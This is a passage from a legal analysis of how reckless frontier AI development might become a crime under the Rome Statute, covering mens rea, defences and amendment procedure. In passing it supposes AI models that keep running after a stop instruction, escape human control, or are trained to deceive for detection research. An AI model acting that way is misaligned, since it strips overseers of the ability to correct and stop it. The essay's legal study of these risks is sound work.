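National courts often accept crimes that depend on a list someone else maintains. The closest American precedent to the director-general's emergency power is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress had let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily, without the usual procedure, to avoid an imminent danger to the public. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making a drug called Euphoria while it was temporarily banned, argued that Congress could not hand over the power to create crimes.

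The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions. Congress had decided that making banned drugs was a crime and had set the conditions for banning more drugs, including 30 days' public notice. The Toubys could also have challenged the ban itself at their trial. The director-general's power in the draft treaty has weaker safeguards, because a change can take effect without notice and the draft's only stated condition is a security risk.

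Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been stricter. In 2016 it struck down criminal penalties in a law on beef labels because the law left a ministry to decide which breaches of European rules were crimes. The court held that the legislature itself must make clear what people can be punished for.

These cases suggest that the definition of an AI crime could refer to a number set outside the Statute if the Statute itself defined the forbidden conduct. The Statute should also fix the grounds for changing the number, require public notice, and let defendants challenge the change in court. Judges at the International Criminal Court would not have to follow national rulings, but Article 21 allows them to draw on general principles of national law when other sources don't provide an answer.

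### The argument over ecocide

Campaigners who want to make environmental destruction an international crime have already faced the choice between clear rules and flexible ones. In 2021 an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation published a definition in which ecocide means "unlawful or wanton acts". The person must also know that the acts have a "substantial likelihood" of harming the environment, and the harm must be severe as well as either widespread or long-term. The panel defined the main terms:

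- Wanton means with reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
- Severe damage means "very serious adverse changes" or other very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on people or resources.
- Widespread damage extends "beyond a limited geographic area", crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a species or a large number of people.
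- Long-term damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it "within a reasonable period of time".

ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work* argues that these terms are too vague for Article 22. It tests them on the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, which supplied 42% of the country's generating capacity in 2010 but also flooded forests, harmed fish and displaced more than 6,000 indigenous people. A government that wants electricity and a village that has lost its land would disagree about whether the damage was "clearly excessive" compared with the benefits, and the definition does not settle whose view counts. A company planning a similar dam could not know beforehand whether it was committing a crime.

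The panel avoided numerical thresholds because earlier treaties on environmental damage in war had been read as requiring harm over hundreds or thousands of square kilometres, and critics said these figures left out serious cases. It avoided a list of forbidden acts because it feared the list would be incomplete and would seem to permit everything left off it.

Mackintosh, who helped lead the panel, defends the wording as familiar. "Severe", "widespread" and "long-term" come from existing law on environmental damage in war, and "unlawful" and "wanton" already appear together in the Rome Statute's war crime of destroying property. The panel left "unlawful" undefined so that prosecutors could rely on national as well as international law. According to Killean, panel member Christina Voigt has defended the definition as a compromise that states might adopt.

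The reply only partly answers the objection, because judges have mostly applied words like these in war, where they can weigh the damage from a particular attack against its military value. Weighing a dam's harm against a country's economic development is much less certain. Killean and the ICC Forum piece both recommend a middle course that combines a general definition, a list of examples and a final category for similar acts.

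An AI crime modelled on ecocide might cover unlawful or wanton development by people who know of a substantial likelihood of mass death or loss of human control. Its drafters could only partly rely on Mackintosh's defence, because "mass death" is reasonably clear but "loss of human control" has no history in criminal law. A model that keeps running after an instruction to stop has escaped control in a trivial sense, and a court would need to know how much more the crime required. The word "unlawful" would be more useful because it could refer to AI limits in treaties and national law, which governments could update without amending the Statute. However, the same training run could then be a crime in one country and legal in another.

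### Could developers be tried after a disaster?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks developers could face trial even if no law forbids their work today. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagines a "warning shot", an AI disaster large enough to alarm the world but small enough to survive. The public demands justice, and those responsible are tried in what Elmore calls "the Berkeley trials". Elmore expects them to argue that no law prohibited building superintelligence, and replies that the defendants at Nuremberg made the same argument and lost.

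At the International Criminal Court, the developers would win the argument that their conduct was not a crime when it took place. If member states created an AI crime after the disaster, Article 22 would still bar prosecution for earlier conduct. If the United States then joined the Court, Article 11 would normally limit the Court to crimes committed after the country joined. The United States could accept jurisdiction over earlier events by special declaration, but only for crimes the Statute already defined when those events occurred.

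The comparison with Nuremberg is also weaker than it looks. The judges reasoned that Germany had renounced aggressive war in a 1928 treaty, so its leaders must have known they were doing wrong. The mass killings that the tribunal punished as crimes against humanity were murder in any legal system, and the Allies had already used that phrase in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians. AI developers have broken no comparable treaty, and their governments have mostly encouraged them.

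But the Rome Statute's rules bind only the Court. States could set up a special tribunal, as the Security Council did for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, after some of the crimes had taken place. The UN secretary-general advised that the tribunal should apply only existing rules that were beyond doubt part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Reckless AI development is not a crime under customary law.

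Human rights law would also be an obstacle, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids punishment for acts that were not crimes when they took place. It makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles recognised by the community of nations. Prosecutors in Elmore's trials could argue that almost every country punishes people who recklessly cause death. This argument might succeed if a disaster killed thousands and they could prove who had caused it. It would not cover developers who had only created a danger, because many countries have no general offence of doing so.

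Legislatures have lawfully extended criminal statutes to acts committed before they were passed. CJAD's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, a page in a legal database hosted by the University of Nottingham, reproduces a British provision that lets courts try some earlier acts of genocide and war crimes, but only if the act was already an offence under older British law. A similar law for AI would cover only ordinary crimes such as manslaughter, which prosecutors could already charge.

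Elmore may well be right that a disaster would create a demand for punishment, and governments under that pressure might ignore the principle of legality and let courts convict people of something that was legal when they did it. Elmore points out that AI companies have repeatedly talked about the danger while pressing ahead, but their warnings don't make the development a crime. For the threat of trial to deter developers now, governments would have to define the crime before a disaster.

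## What state of mind should the crime require?

A new crime would work best if it punished people who knowingly break a limit on AI training, whatever they believe about the danger. A more serious version could cover those who also know that a catastrophe is substantially likely. Almost every AI developer would escape conviction under the International Criminal Court's usual standard, which requires a person to want the harm or be nearly certain of it. But member states can set a different standard for a new crime.

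No court has considered the mental element, the state of mind a prosecutor must prove, in a case about AI development. Anyone applying the rules to developers has to reason from the Rome Statute and cases about wars.

### What Article 30 requires

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the rules for a particular crime provide otherwise.

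A person intends an act if they mean to do it. This would be easy to prove against a developer, since developers train frontier models deliberately. A person intends a consequence, such as people dying, if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

People who do not want the harm but know it will happen therefore count as intending it. Badar (2009), in *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute Without It?*, gives the example of a soldier who wants to destroy a building and knows that civilians are inside. The soldier may wish they were elsewhere, but legally intends to kill them. *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* finds this extension of intent in almost every legal system.

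Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of harm without wanting the harm or being sure it will happen. For example, a soldier is reckless if he thinks there might be civilians inside a building and fires on it anyway without good reason. The Court did not settle until 2014 whether Article 30 covers recklessness or anything similar.

### How the Court ruled out recklessness

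The question first came up in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. In January 2007 the judges who confirmed the charges held that a person can have intent if they know their actions may result in a crime and accept that outcome. Lawyers in continental Europe call this state of mind dolus eventualis.

Badar explains that if the risk was substantial, the judges proposed that they could infer acceptance from the person's decision to go ahead. If the risk was low, the person must have clearly or expressly accepted the result. Someone who saw a risk but never reconciled themselves to the outcome was reckless, and not guilty. According to Opinio Juris' *The ICC, Lubanga, and the Tricky Mens Rea of Conscripting Child Soldiers* (2007), the judges thought Lubanga's group planned to recruit young people in general, which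 carried an "objective risk" of taking in children under 15.

Another panel rejected this reading two years later. Prosecutors wanted to try Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had raped, killed and looted in the Central African Republic, as a joint perpetrator of those crimes. The International Criminal Court (2009) held that Article 30 covers neither dolus eventualis nor recklessness. The drafters had written that a consequence "will" occur, not that it "may" or "might". The panel took "will" to mean "virtual certainty", where the consequence will follow unless something unexpected prevents it.

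The judges also looked at the negotiations. Drafts of the Statute had contained a paragraph defining recklessness, but a working group deleted it at the Rome conference in 1998.

When the trial judges convicted Lubanga in 2012, they adopted the strict reading but also wrote that his plan had to carry "a sufficient risk" of crime. *The Problem of Risk*, a law journal article, argues that these words made it possible to convict people for reckless conduct. Porro (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, recounts that the trial judges in the Katanga case nevertheless kept to the strict reading in March 2014. That December, the International Criminal Court (2014) settled the matter in Lubanga's appeal. It confirmed that the standard is virtual certainty and said his trial judges should have avoided the word "risk".

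Lubanga still lost, because his associates had already been recruiting and training children under 15 when they made the plan, so they could be virtually certain that it would bring in more of them. A prosecutor could not prove certainty about an AI catastrophe in this way, because none has happened.

*Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) reports that most commentators agree with the Court, though some still argue that Article 30 covers certain kinds of conscious risk-taking.

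### Why a 25% chance is not knowledge

Someone who accepts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe knows that one could occur, but not that it will. Under Article 30, they would not have intended the resulting deaths, even if the catastrophe happened as they had feared.

Even the 70% chance of extinction that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave would not be enough, because it leaves a 30% chance of survival. The Court has never set a numerical threshold for virtual certainty, but Greipl quotes trial judges who said it must be "nearly impossible" for the person to foresee that the harm will not happen.

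These estimates also cover AI development as a whole, while a court would try someone for particular training runs. If 20 equally dangerous runs together carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, each would carry a risk of about 1.4%. A prosecutor might add the runs together, since the judges in Lubanga's case considered a plan his group carried out over a long period. But even at 2% a run, a company would need 228 runs before the chance of catastrophe reached 99%.

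The unpredictability of AI also protects developers. Greipl, who writes about soldiers using learning systems to commit war crimes, argues that to be guilty, a person must probably foresee the essential course of events as well as the result. Nobody can say in any detail how a superintelligence would kill people, so a developer could more easily argue than a soldier that they did not foresee the course of events.

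The broader reading of intent from 2007 would not have helped prosecutors much. A court might well consider a 10% risk low, and it would then need proof that the executive had clearly accepted a catastrophe as a possible result. Heads of AI companies usually say they are working to prevent one. According to Badar, German law treats a person who trusts that the harm will not happen as only negligent.

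### Setting a different standard

Member states have already departed from Article 30. People who misuse a flag of truce or an enemy uniform and cause death or serious injury can be guilty of a war crime even if they knew only that this "could" happen. The Case Matrix Network, an online guide to the Court's law, describes this as a way to lower the usual threshold. For the crime of recruiting child soldiers, it is enough that the recruiter "should have known" the child was under 15.

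The ecocide panel also set its own standard, knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage, because it thought the default in Article 30 was too narrow. A mining executive usually does not intend to pollute a river, and may think that the dam holding back the waste will probably survive. That executive would not be guilty under Article 30. Mackintosh explains that under the panel's definition, a person is guilty for going ahead "in full knowledge of the risk". Since the damage need not happen, prosecutors also do not have to prove that the accused caused it.

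Defining the crime as creating a danger would make the required knowledge easier to prove, even under Article 30. Greipl notes that in criminal law a "consequence" can be a risk of harm as well as the harm itself. If the forbidden result were a serious danger of mass death, the accused would have to know only that the danger would arise. A chief executive who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% would know of the danger without being certain of the deaths, and the estimate would be evidence of that knowledge. Drafters would still be wise to spell out the standard, because judges must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

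### The alternatives

A crime that required the purpose of causing a catastrophe would cover someone who built an AI to kill people, and hardly anyone else. Purpose would be much easier to prove if the crime instead required the purpose of building superintelligence. Meta, for example, named an AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But developers who were sure that their superintelligence would be safe would then be guilty too.

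The ecocide standard is knowledge of a substantial likelihood of harm. Its weakness is the word "substantial", which judges could interpret in different ways. The International Criminal Court noted in the Bemba decision that judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had treated similar ideas differently. Some asked whether the result was "most likely", while others thought that even a minimal risk could be enough if a killer was manifestly indifferent to human life. A 10% risk would fail the first test but might pass the second. Drafters could avoid this dispute by lowering the required likelihood as the possible harm grows, just as most people would ignore a 10% chance of rain but would not board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

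Recklessness can cover smaller risks if the expected benefits do not justify them. The ecocide definition also uses a form of recklessness, but only for acts that break no other law.

Negligence would cover people who did not see the danger but should have. Many countries punish grossly negligent killing. Chatham House argues that the gravity of an international crime weighs against convicting people without fault. Negligence is a kind of fault, but a mild one for a crime classed with genocide.

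If the crime were training above a limit or without a licence, the prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone thought the training might cause. Article 30 could stay as it is, because the developer means to train the model and knows the facts that make the training illegal. Under Article 32, an honest mistake about the amount of computing would be a defence, but not knowing that training above the limit was a crime would not.

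### The rule for commanders

Article 28 already holds some people responsible for crimes they failed to notice. A military commander is guilty if they knew or "should have known" that forces under their control were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take reasonable steps to stop them or have them investigated. Commanders put armed people in the field and have the power to find out what they are doing. The prosecutor has to show more for a civilian superior, who is responsible only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

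Bemba's case shows how much this can matter. Judges found insufficient evidence that he intended his troops' crimes, but let the case go ahead against him as their commander. The trial judges convicted him in 2016. Appeal judges overturned the verdict in 2018, partly because they disagreed with the trial judges about his efforts to stop the crimes.

Chatham House thinks the heads of digital companies could be responsible as civilian superiors, and cites Ferdinand Nahimana, whom the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted as a superior at a radio station whose staff incited genocide. But superiors are responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An AI model is not a subordinate in law, and an AI laboratory's engineers, if they intended no harm, have committed no existing international crime.

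Article 28 would therefore matter only once an AI crime existed. A chief executive who ignored clear reports that engineers had begun a training run without a licence could then be guilty along with them.

### Four defendants

Suppose four people work for different companies, each of which trains a dangerous model above an international limit and without approval.

- The executive has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25% and orders the run anyway.
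- The engineer knows about these warnings, follows instructions, and believes a manager who says that the company has approval.
- The sceptic, a chief scientist, sincerely thinks that talk of catastrophe is nonsense.
- The safety researcher trains a model to deceive people in order to find ways of detecting deception.

| What the crime requires | Executive | Engineer | Sceptic | Safety researcher |
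|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of causing a catastrophe | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Virtual certainty of one | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge that one is substantially likely | Guilty, if 10 to 25% is substantial | Only if the engineer believed the warnings | Not guilty | Depends on the precautions |
| Recklessness | Probably guilty | Possibly guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty if the risk was justified |
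| Negligence | Probably guilty | Possibly guilty | Guilty only if the belief was unreasonable | Depends on the precautions |
| Knowing breach of the limit or licence | Guilty | Not guilty, because of the mistake | Guilty | Guilty, unless the law exempts research |

An executive's public statements would be strong evidence, but the defence could attack them. Amodei's figure, for instance, combined accidents with deliberate misuse and conflict between countries, so it does not measure the danger of Anthropic's own training. An estimate given in an interview is also a rough guess. An internal report on one training run, with test results attached, would show much more clearly what an executive knew when approving that run.

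The engineer could not escape liability by saying they had followed instructions. Article 33 limits that defence to people who had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and received an order that was not manifestly unlawful. Most employees can refuse or resign, so they would not meet the first condition. A soldier in a military AI programme might have a real defence, since an order to train a model is less obviously unlawful than an order to shoot prisoners. The Statute always treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, and member states could add the AI crime to that rule.

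A sincere sceptic would escape conviction under any standard that requires awareness of the danger. Judges can infer beliefs from evidence, so someone who claimed to be a sceptic but discussed human extinction in private messages would struggle to convince them. To convict a sincere sceptic of negligence, a court would have to find that no reasonable expert could doubt the danger, but Klainerman and others do doubt it.

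The safety researcher may understand the danger better than anyone, and so could look like the guiltiest of the four. Under a recklessness standard, the researcher could be acquitted if, for example, the model was small and had no internet connection. But frontier laboratories often say they build powerful AI to make it safe, so they could all claim the same excuse. Licensing safety research would be clearer than leaving judges to decide who deserved the excuse.

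### "A rival would have built it first"

An executive on trial would probably argue that a less careful rival was about to build the same system. The closest existing defence is in Article 31, which excuses conduct caused by a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else. The accused must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid. The threat can come from other people or from circumstances outside the accused's control, so the article covers necessity as well as duress.

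The executive could meet some of these conditions. If a rival's model might kill everyone, it threatens other people's lives, and the executive does not intend any harm. Losing customers or investors would not count as such a threat. Imminence is harder to show, because a rival's project might be years from completion and might never produce anything dangerous.

Necessity is the main difficulty. Building a second dangerous model does not by itself stop the first. Suppose the rival's model carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the careful company's model carries 5%. If the careful company's success persuades the rival to give up, the risk falls from 20% to 5%. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, it rises to 24%. The executive would need evidence that the rival would have stopped, and would have to explain why warning a regulator was not a reasonable alternative.

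Courts have been wary of such defences even when the threat was immediate. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in the Srebrenica massacre in 1995 and said that his commanders would have shot him if he had refused. In 1997 appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people. The Rome Statute is more permissive, since Article 31 allows duress as a defence even to killing. But commercial rivalry is far less coercive than the threat Erdemović described.

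The executive could not claim self-defence either, because Article 31 requires an imminent and unlawful use of force, and a rival's training run is not a use of force.

The race would matter more if the crime required recklessness, which depends on whether the risk was justified. A company that showed it had made the world safer might not be reckless. But every company could make this argument by pointing to its competitors, and judges might acquit them all. A crime of knowingly breaking a training limit that also bound the company's rivals would leave much less room for this argument.

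### The reward for not looking

Any standard based on awareness of the danger gives companies a reason not to study it. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One hires outside testers, who estimate a 15% chance that the model will escape human control. Its chief executive reads their report and continues. The other company runs no tests. If the crime requires recklessness, the first company's chief executive may go to prison while the second company's goes free.

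If the crime required knowledge of the risk, lawyers might advise companies to cancel tests, keep risk estimates out of emails and send worrying results to fewer people. Prosecutors would then have less evidence.

Many national courts partly address this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and chooses not to open it cannot use ignorance as a defense. The civilian rule in Article 28 similarly covers superiors who consciously disregard clear information. But both approaches require that the person ignored some warning, and a company that never ran a test might not have received one. A negligence standard would cover such cases, though it would also allow courts to convict people who sincerely saw no danger.

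Governments could instead make testing compulsory and punish companies that skip it. They could also protect people who report problems. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of flight rules to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, so safety officials learn about problems that pilots might otherwise hide. An AI law could similarly stop prosecutors from using the results of voluntary safety tests against a company, but only if the company reported them and paused its training.

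## How would a new crime be added to the Rome Statute, and whom would it bind?

Any member state can propose a new crime, and 84 of the Court's 125 members could adopt it even if the rest objected. The crime would bind only the members that accepted it. Developers from a member that refused probably could not be charged, even for work in a country that had accepted it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court could charge American or Chinese nationals for work in such a country.

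No state has proposed an AI crime, so we have to use the Rome Statute's text and the record of other amendments to infer how the rules would apply to one.

### From proposal to adoption

The procedure is in Article 121, which Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces in full. Any member state, however small, can start the process by sending its proposed text to the UN secretary-general, who must promptly circulate it to the other members. The United States and China cannot propose amendments because they are not members.

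At least three months later, the Assembly of States Parties decides at its next meeting whether to take up the proposal. This needs only a majority of those present and voting, or 63 votes if every member takes part. The Assembly can then deal with the text itself or call a Review Conference, a special meeting to consider changes to the Statute.

In practice, most proposals first go to the Working Group on Amendments, which the Assembly set up in 2009 and which Article 121 does not mention. They can stay there for years. Mexico's proposal to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime has been with the group since it began. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), the group met twice in 2024, and Mexico briefly introduced its text again. A proposal for an AI crime could stall for a similar reason. Britain and France, both parties to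 the Statute, regard nuclear weapons as vital to their security, and some governments now talk about AI in the same way.

Members try to adopt amendments by consensus. If they cannot, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, present or not, so 42 governments could block a new crime by not attending. *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* (2008), an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, points out that this is stricter than the Assembly's usual rule, which counts only members present and voting. When attendance is low, 42 votes can decide an ordinary question of substance, half the number needed to adopt a crime.

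The totals will fall if the seven states that have given notice leave and nobody replaces them.

| Step | Rule | With 125 members | With 118 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up the proposal | Majority of those present and voting | Up to 63 | Up to 60 |
| Adopt it without consensus | Two-thirds of all members | 84 | 79 |
| Bring a general amendment into force | Ratification by seven-eighths of members | 110 | 104 |
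| Bring a new crime into force | Ratification by each member for itself | 1 | 1 |

### Ratification

After an amendment is adopted, governments must ratify it, usually with their parliaments' approval, before it can bind anyone. Article 121 has two rules for what happens after ratification.

Under the general rule in paragraph 4, an amendment takes effect for all members, including those that voted against it, one year after seven-eighths of members ratify it. Sixteen members could therefore stop an amendment by not ratifying it. A member that still objects after an amendment takes effect has a year to leave the Court without the usual twelve months' notice.

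No amendment has met this test. In 2015 members agreed to delete Article 124, a transitional clause that lets a new member keep its nationals and territory out of the Court's war crimes jurisdiction for seven years. Only France and Colombia had used the clause, so few governments had reason to object. By September 2026, 29 states had ratified the deletion. At that pace, the 110th ratification would come in the 2050s.

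Paragraph 5 sets a different rule for amendments to Articles 5 to 8, which list and define the crimes. These amendments take effect only for members that accept them, one year after each member ratifies. A new AI crime would come under this rule because drafters would have to add it to the list in Article 5. If a member has not accepted the amendment, the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" over the new crime "when committed by that State Party's nationals or on its territory".

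Older copies of the Statute mention only Article 5 in this paragraph because Article 5 contained both the list of crimes and their definitions when the drafters wrote the paragraph. They later moved the definitions to separate articles, and the members corrected the paragraph to match.

Some changes that campaigners want would probably still need 110 ratifications. Killean, who supports a crime of ecocide, argues that the Court should be able to try companies as well as people. Extending an AI crime to companies would mean rewriting Article 25, which limits the Court to natural persons and is not covered by paragraph 5. Minor adjustments should be easier, because the amendments on aggression also altered Articles 9, 20 and 25, and members brought the whole package into force under paragraph 5.

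Paragraph 5 lets a new crime take effect quickly in a few countries. If a government sent a proposal to the secretary-general in January 2027, the Assembly could adopt it at the end of that year. If one parliament ratified it within weeks, the crime would apply to that country from around the end of 2028. No amendment has taken effect that quickly. Members adopted a ban on biological weapons in December 2017, Luxembourg was among the first to ratify it in April 2019, and the ban took effect a year later.

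The biological weapons amendment also shows which members might accept an AI crime. Thirty members had ratified it by December 2026. Among members with significant AI industries, Germany had ratified it, but Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea had not. All six had given up biological weapons decades earlier, so the amendment would have required almost nothing new of them. They would have much more to lose by accepting a crime that could send managers of their own AI companies to prison. If Britain and France were as slow to accept it, the Court could not prosecute managers at Google DeepMind in London or Mistral in Paris for it.

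*‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* notes that the Statute lets any member refer a situation to the prosecutor, even if it involves a crime that the member has not accepted. Britain, for example, could protect its own laboratories by rejecting the new crime and still ask the prosecutor to investigate Germany's.

A state that joins the Court after the crime is added might also avoid it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that joins after an amendment has taken effect is a party to the amended treaty unless it expresses a different intention. Lawyers have debated whether new members of the Court could use this exception to refuse an added crime.

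### Nine cases

Suppose Germany accepts the AI crime, Britain remains a member of the Court but does not accept it, and the United States is still not a member. A company carries out an illegal training run, with all the relevant work in one country. The table shows whether the Court could try the developer without a referral from the Security Council, on the usual reading of paragraph 5.

| Place of training | German developer | British developer | American developer |
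|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (accepted) | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Britain (member, not accepted) | No | No | No |
| United States (non-member) | Disputed | No | No |

Only one of the nine answers is a clear yes. For genocide, eight would be, because either the place of the crime or the suspect's nationality is enough to give the court jurisdiction. The exception would be the American working in the United States.

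The difference comes from the words "nationals or on its territory", which exclude both crimes committed by a non-accepting member's nationals and crimes committed on its territory. If Germany accepted the amendment and Britain did not, a British manager could run the project in Berlin without risk of prosecution in The Hague, and a German manager could avoid the charge by moving the whole project to London. Any government that wanted to attract AI companies would have a reason not to ratify.

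*‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* argues for a narrower reading that would fit the Court's ordinary rules better. If that reading is correct, one state's refusal would not cancel another state's acceptance, so the Court could try both the British developer working in Berlin and the German developer working in London.

Governments have not relied on that reading. In November 2024 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu circulated a paper on widening the Court's power over aggression. They warned of a view that paragraph 5 requires ratification by both the state where the crime took place and the suspect's own state. To avoid that requirement, they proposed wording that would let the Court act if "one or more" of those states had ratified.

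The drafters of an AI crime could copy this wording, but it might not work. Britain could argue that because it never accepted the amendment, the amendment cannot remove its existing protection under paragraph 5.

### Are non-members worse off than members that refuse?

Article 121(5) protects a "State Party which has not accepted the amendment" but does not mention countries that never joined the Court. If the Court's ordinary jurisdiction rules apply to those countries, developers from the United States, which is trying to dismantle the Court, could have less protection than British developers. For example, if Germany accepted the amendment and Britain did not, the Court could try an American working in Berlin but not a British manager in the next office.

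Members tried to prevent this result when they adopted the biological weapons amendment and two other weapons bans in 2017. The preamble to the amendments repeats the protection for members that have not accepted them and adds that the same principle "applies also in respect of States that are not parties to the Statute". If an AI amendment had a similar preamble, and judges followed it, both "disputed" cells in the table would become "no". The Court would also be unable to prosecute the German developer in the United States, because the principle covers crimes committed on a state's territory as well as those committed by its nationals.

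In *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties*, published on Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the preamble has no legal effect. He starts from Article 21, which requires judges to apply the Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the Court's procedural rules first. None of these exempts non-members from the new war crimes, and the exemption appears only in the preamble.

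A defence lawyer could answer that judges must read a treaty in context, which includes its preamble. Heller accepts this but points out that the context also includes the Court's rules on aggression. When members wanted to exclude non-members from those rules in 2010, they wrote the exclusion into the Statute itself, which they would not have needed to do if a sentence in a preamble were enough.

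Heller also thinks the exemption makes little sense. Since 1998 it has been a war crime for a non-member's soldiers to use poison on a member's territory. Under the preamble, the Court could not try the same soldiers for using a biological weapon there. Similarly, if an AI amendment had this preamble, the Court could try a German company's managers for a training run in Berlin, but not an American competitor's managers for the same kind of run.

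A reader commenting on the post called it illogical to give members that refuse an amendment more protection than non-members, and suggested that judges should resolve any doubt in favour of the accused. Heller thought it reasonable to give members more control over new crimes, because they have already accepted the Court's power over genocide, crimes against humanity and most war crimes. He also saw no ambiguity in the clause on non-accepting members. Even if the clause were ambiguous, the reader's rule would not clearly help an American developer, because Article 22 applies it to the definition of a crime and not to the Court's jurisdiction.

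Heller's argument about the text is stronger, but the Court has never had to decide the question, and judges who looked at what the states intended could easily disagree. Heller also agrees with the international lawyer Dapo Akande that leaving non-members out would avoid some difficult questions about immunity, officials' protection from foreign courts. Those questions would arise if a government laboratory did the training, but hardly at all for an ordinary company's staff.

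Members could avoid the dispute by writing a rule for non-members into the amendment, but they would have to do so under heavy American pressure. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the United States wants the Statute changed so that the Court can never try nationals of non-members, wherever they commit their crimes. The United States has given members six months to show progress before it imposes crippling sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has confirmed that the Netherlands, which hosts the Court, is negotiating, and no member has publicly ruled out changing the Statute.

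Changing the general rule would probably take 110 ratifications, because the rule is in Article 12. Exempting non-members from a single new crime would be far easier, since drafters could include the exemption in the amendment. Governments that wanted an AI crime but feared American sanctions would be tempted to offer this exemption, and the crime would then not cover the developers of most of the strongest models.

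### Where the ecocide proposal stands

The closest current example of an attempt to add a crime is the ecocide proposal. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted it to the UN secretary-general and the Working Group on Amendments on 9 September 2024, according to the ICCBA (2025), the association of lawyers who practise at the Court. The Democratic Republic of Congo later supported it (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, *Ecocide Question*, 2026).

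The ecocide proposal would add the crime to the list in Article 5 and insert the 2021 expert panel's definition as a new Article 8 ter. Two months after the proposal, Vanuatu added draft Elements of Crimes. The commentary on these Elements treats people as reckless if they fail to consider the likely damage. A similar rule for AI might cover an executive who cancelled safety tests to avoid learning of the dangers.

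The ecocide proposal has made little progress since. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* reports that the Working Group spent 2025 mainly on aggression, and says it is too soon to expect the required majority for ecocide. In April 2026 a sub-group was still hearing experts on aggression, according to GIPA (2026), an institute that works on aggression. Ecocide was still only a proposal in November.

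The Assembly's 2026 session runs from 30 November to 7 December. Members moved it from New York to The Hague. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that some of the Court's elected officials are under American sanctions and that visa restrictions affected some delegations.

Campaigners are more optimistic. The head of Stop Ecocide International told The Brussels Times that the initiative had "progressed at rocket speed", since hardly anyone had heard of ecocide a few years earlier. She cited an October 2025 vote at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments. Of the 46 states that voted on a resolution supporting the crime, more were in favour than abstained, and a few objected, among them Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Even if all 46 had been in favour and belonged to the Court, they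 would be 38 votes short of the 84 needed.

National ecocide laws have advanced faster. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* records that Belgium's took effect on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a similar bill to parliament two weeks later.

An AI crime would start well behind ecocide, with no agreed definition and no state to sponsor it, but it might find sponsors in the same kind of country. The Pacific island states that sponsor the ecocide proposal contribute little to climate change and could lose their land to it. Most of the Court's members are in a similar position with AI, since they have no frontier laboratory but would share the harm of any catastrophe. But small states are also easier to pressure. Quell reports that Chad cited an American official's request when it decided to leave the Court.

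### A separate treaty instead

Governments could also write a new treaty outside the Court without the Assembly's approval. A few willing states could agree on the text, and the United States and China could join it without joining the Court.

In December 2025 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European countries, opened for signature a convention that requires the countries that join it to punish serious environmental crimes under their own laws. It includes a particularly serious offence of intentionally causing irreversible, extensive and substantial damage to an ecosystem, though it doesn't use the word ecocide.

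A treaty of this kind could cover companies as well as people. The OECD's 1997 convention on bribery, for example, requires its members, including the United States, to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials. An AI treaty could make a company liable for an illegal training run even if prosecutors could not prove which manager ordered it. But if a government repealed its law implementing the treaty, it would be in breach, but its developers would be free to continue.

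A treaty can declare an act an international crime. The Genocide Convention of 1948 calls genocide "a crime under international law" and provides for trials either in the country where the acts took place or before an international court. No permanent court of this kind existed until 2002. An AI treaty could do the same, although at first it would bind only the states that joined.

A separate treaty could not give the International Criminal Court power over the crime, because the Court can try only the crimes listed in its own Statute. A protocol among willing members would not solve this. If they had the 84 votes needed to amend the Statute, they would not need a protocol, because Article 121(5) already lets an amendment take effect for only the members that accept it. If they did not have the votes, the Court could not apply the protocol.

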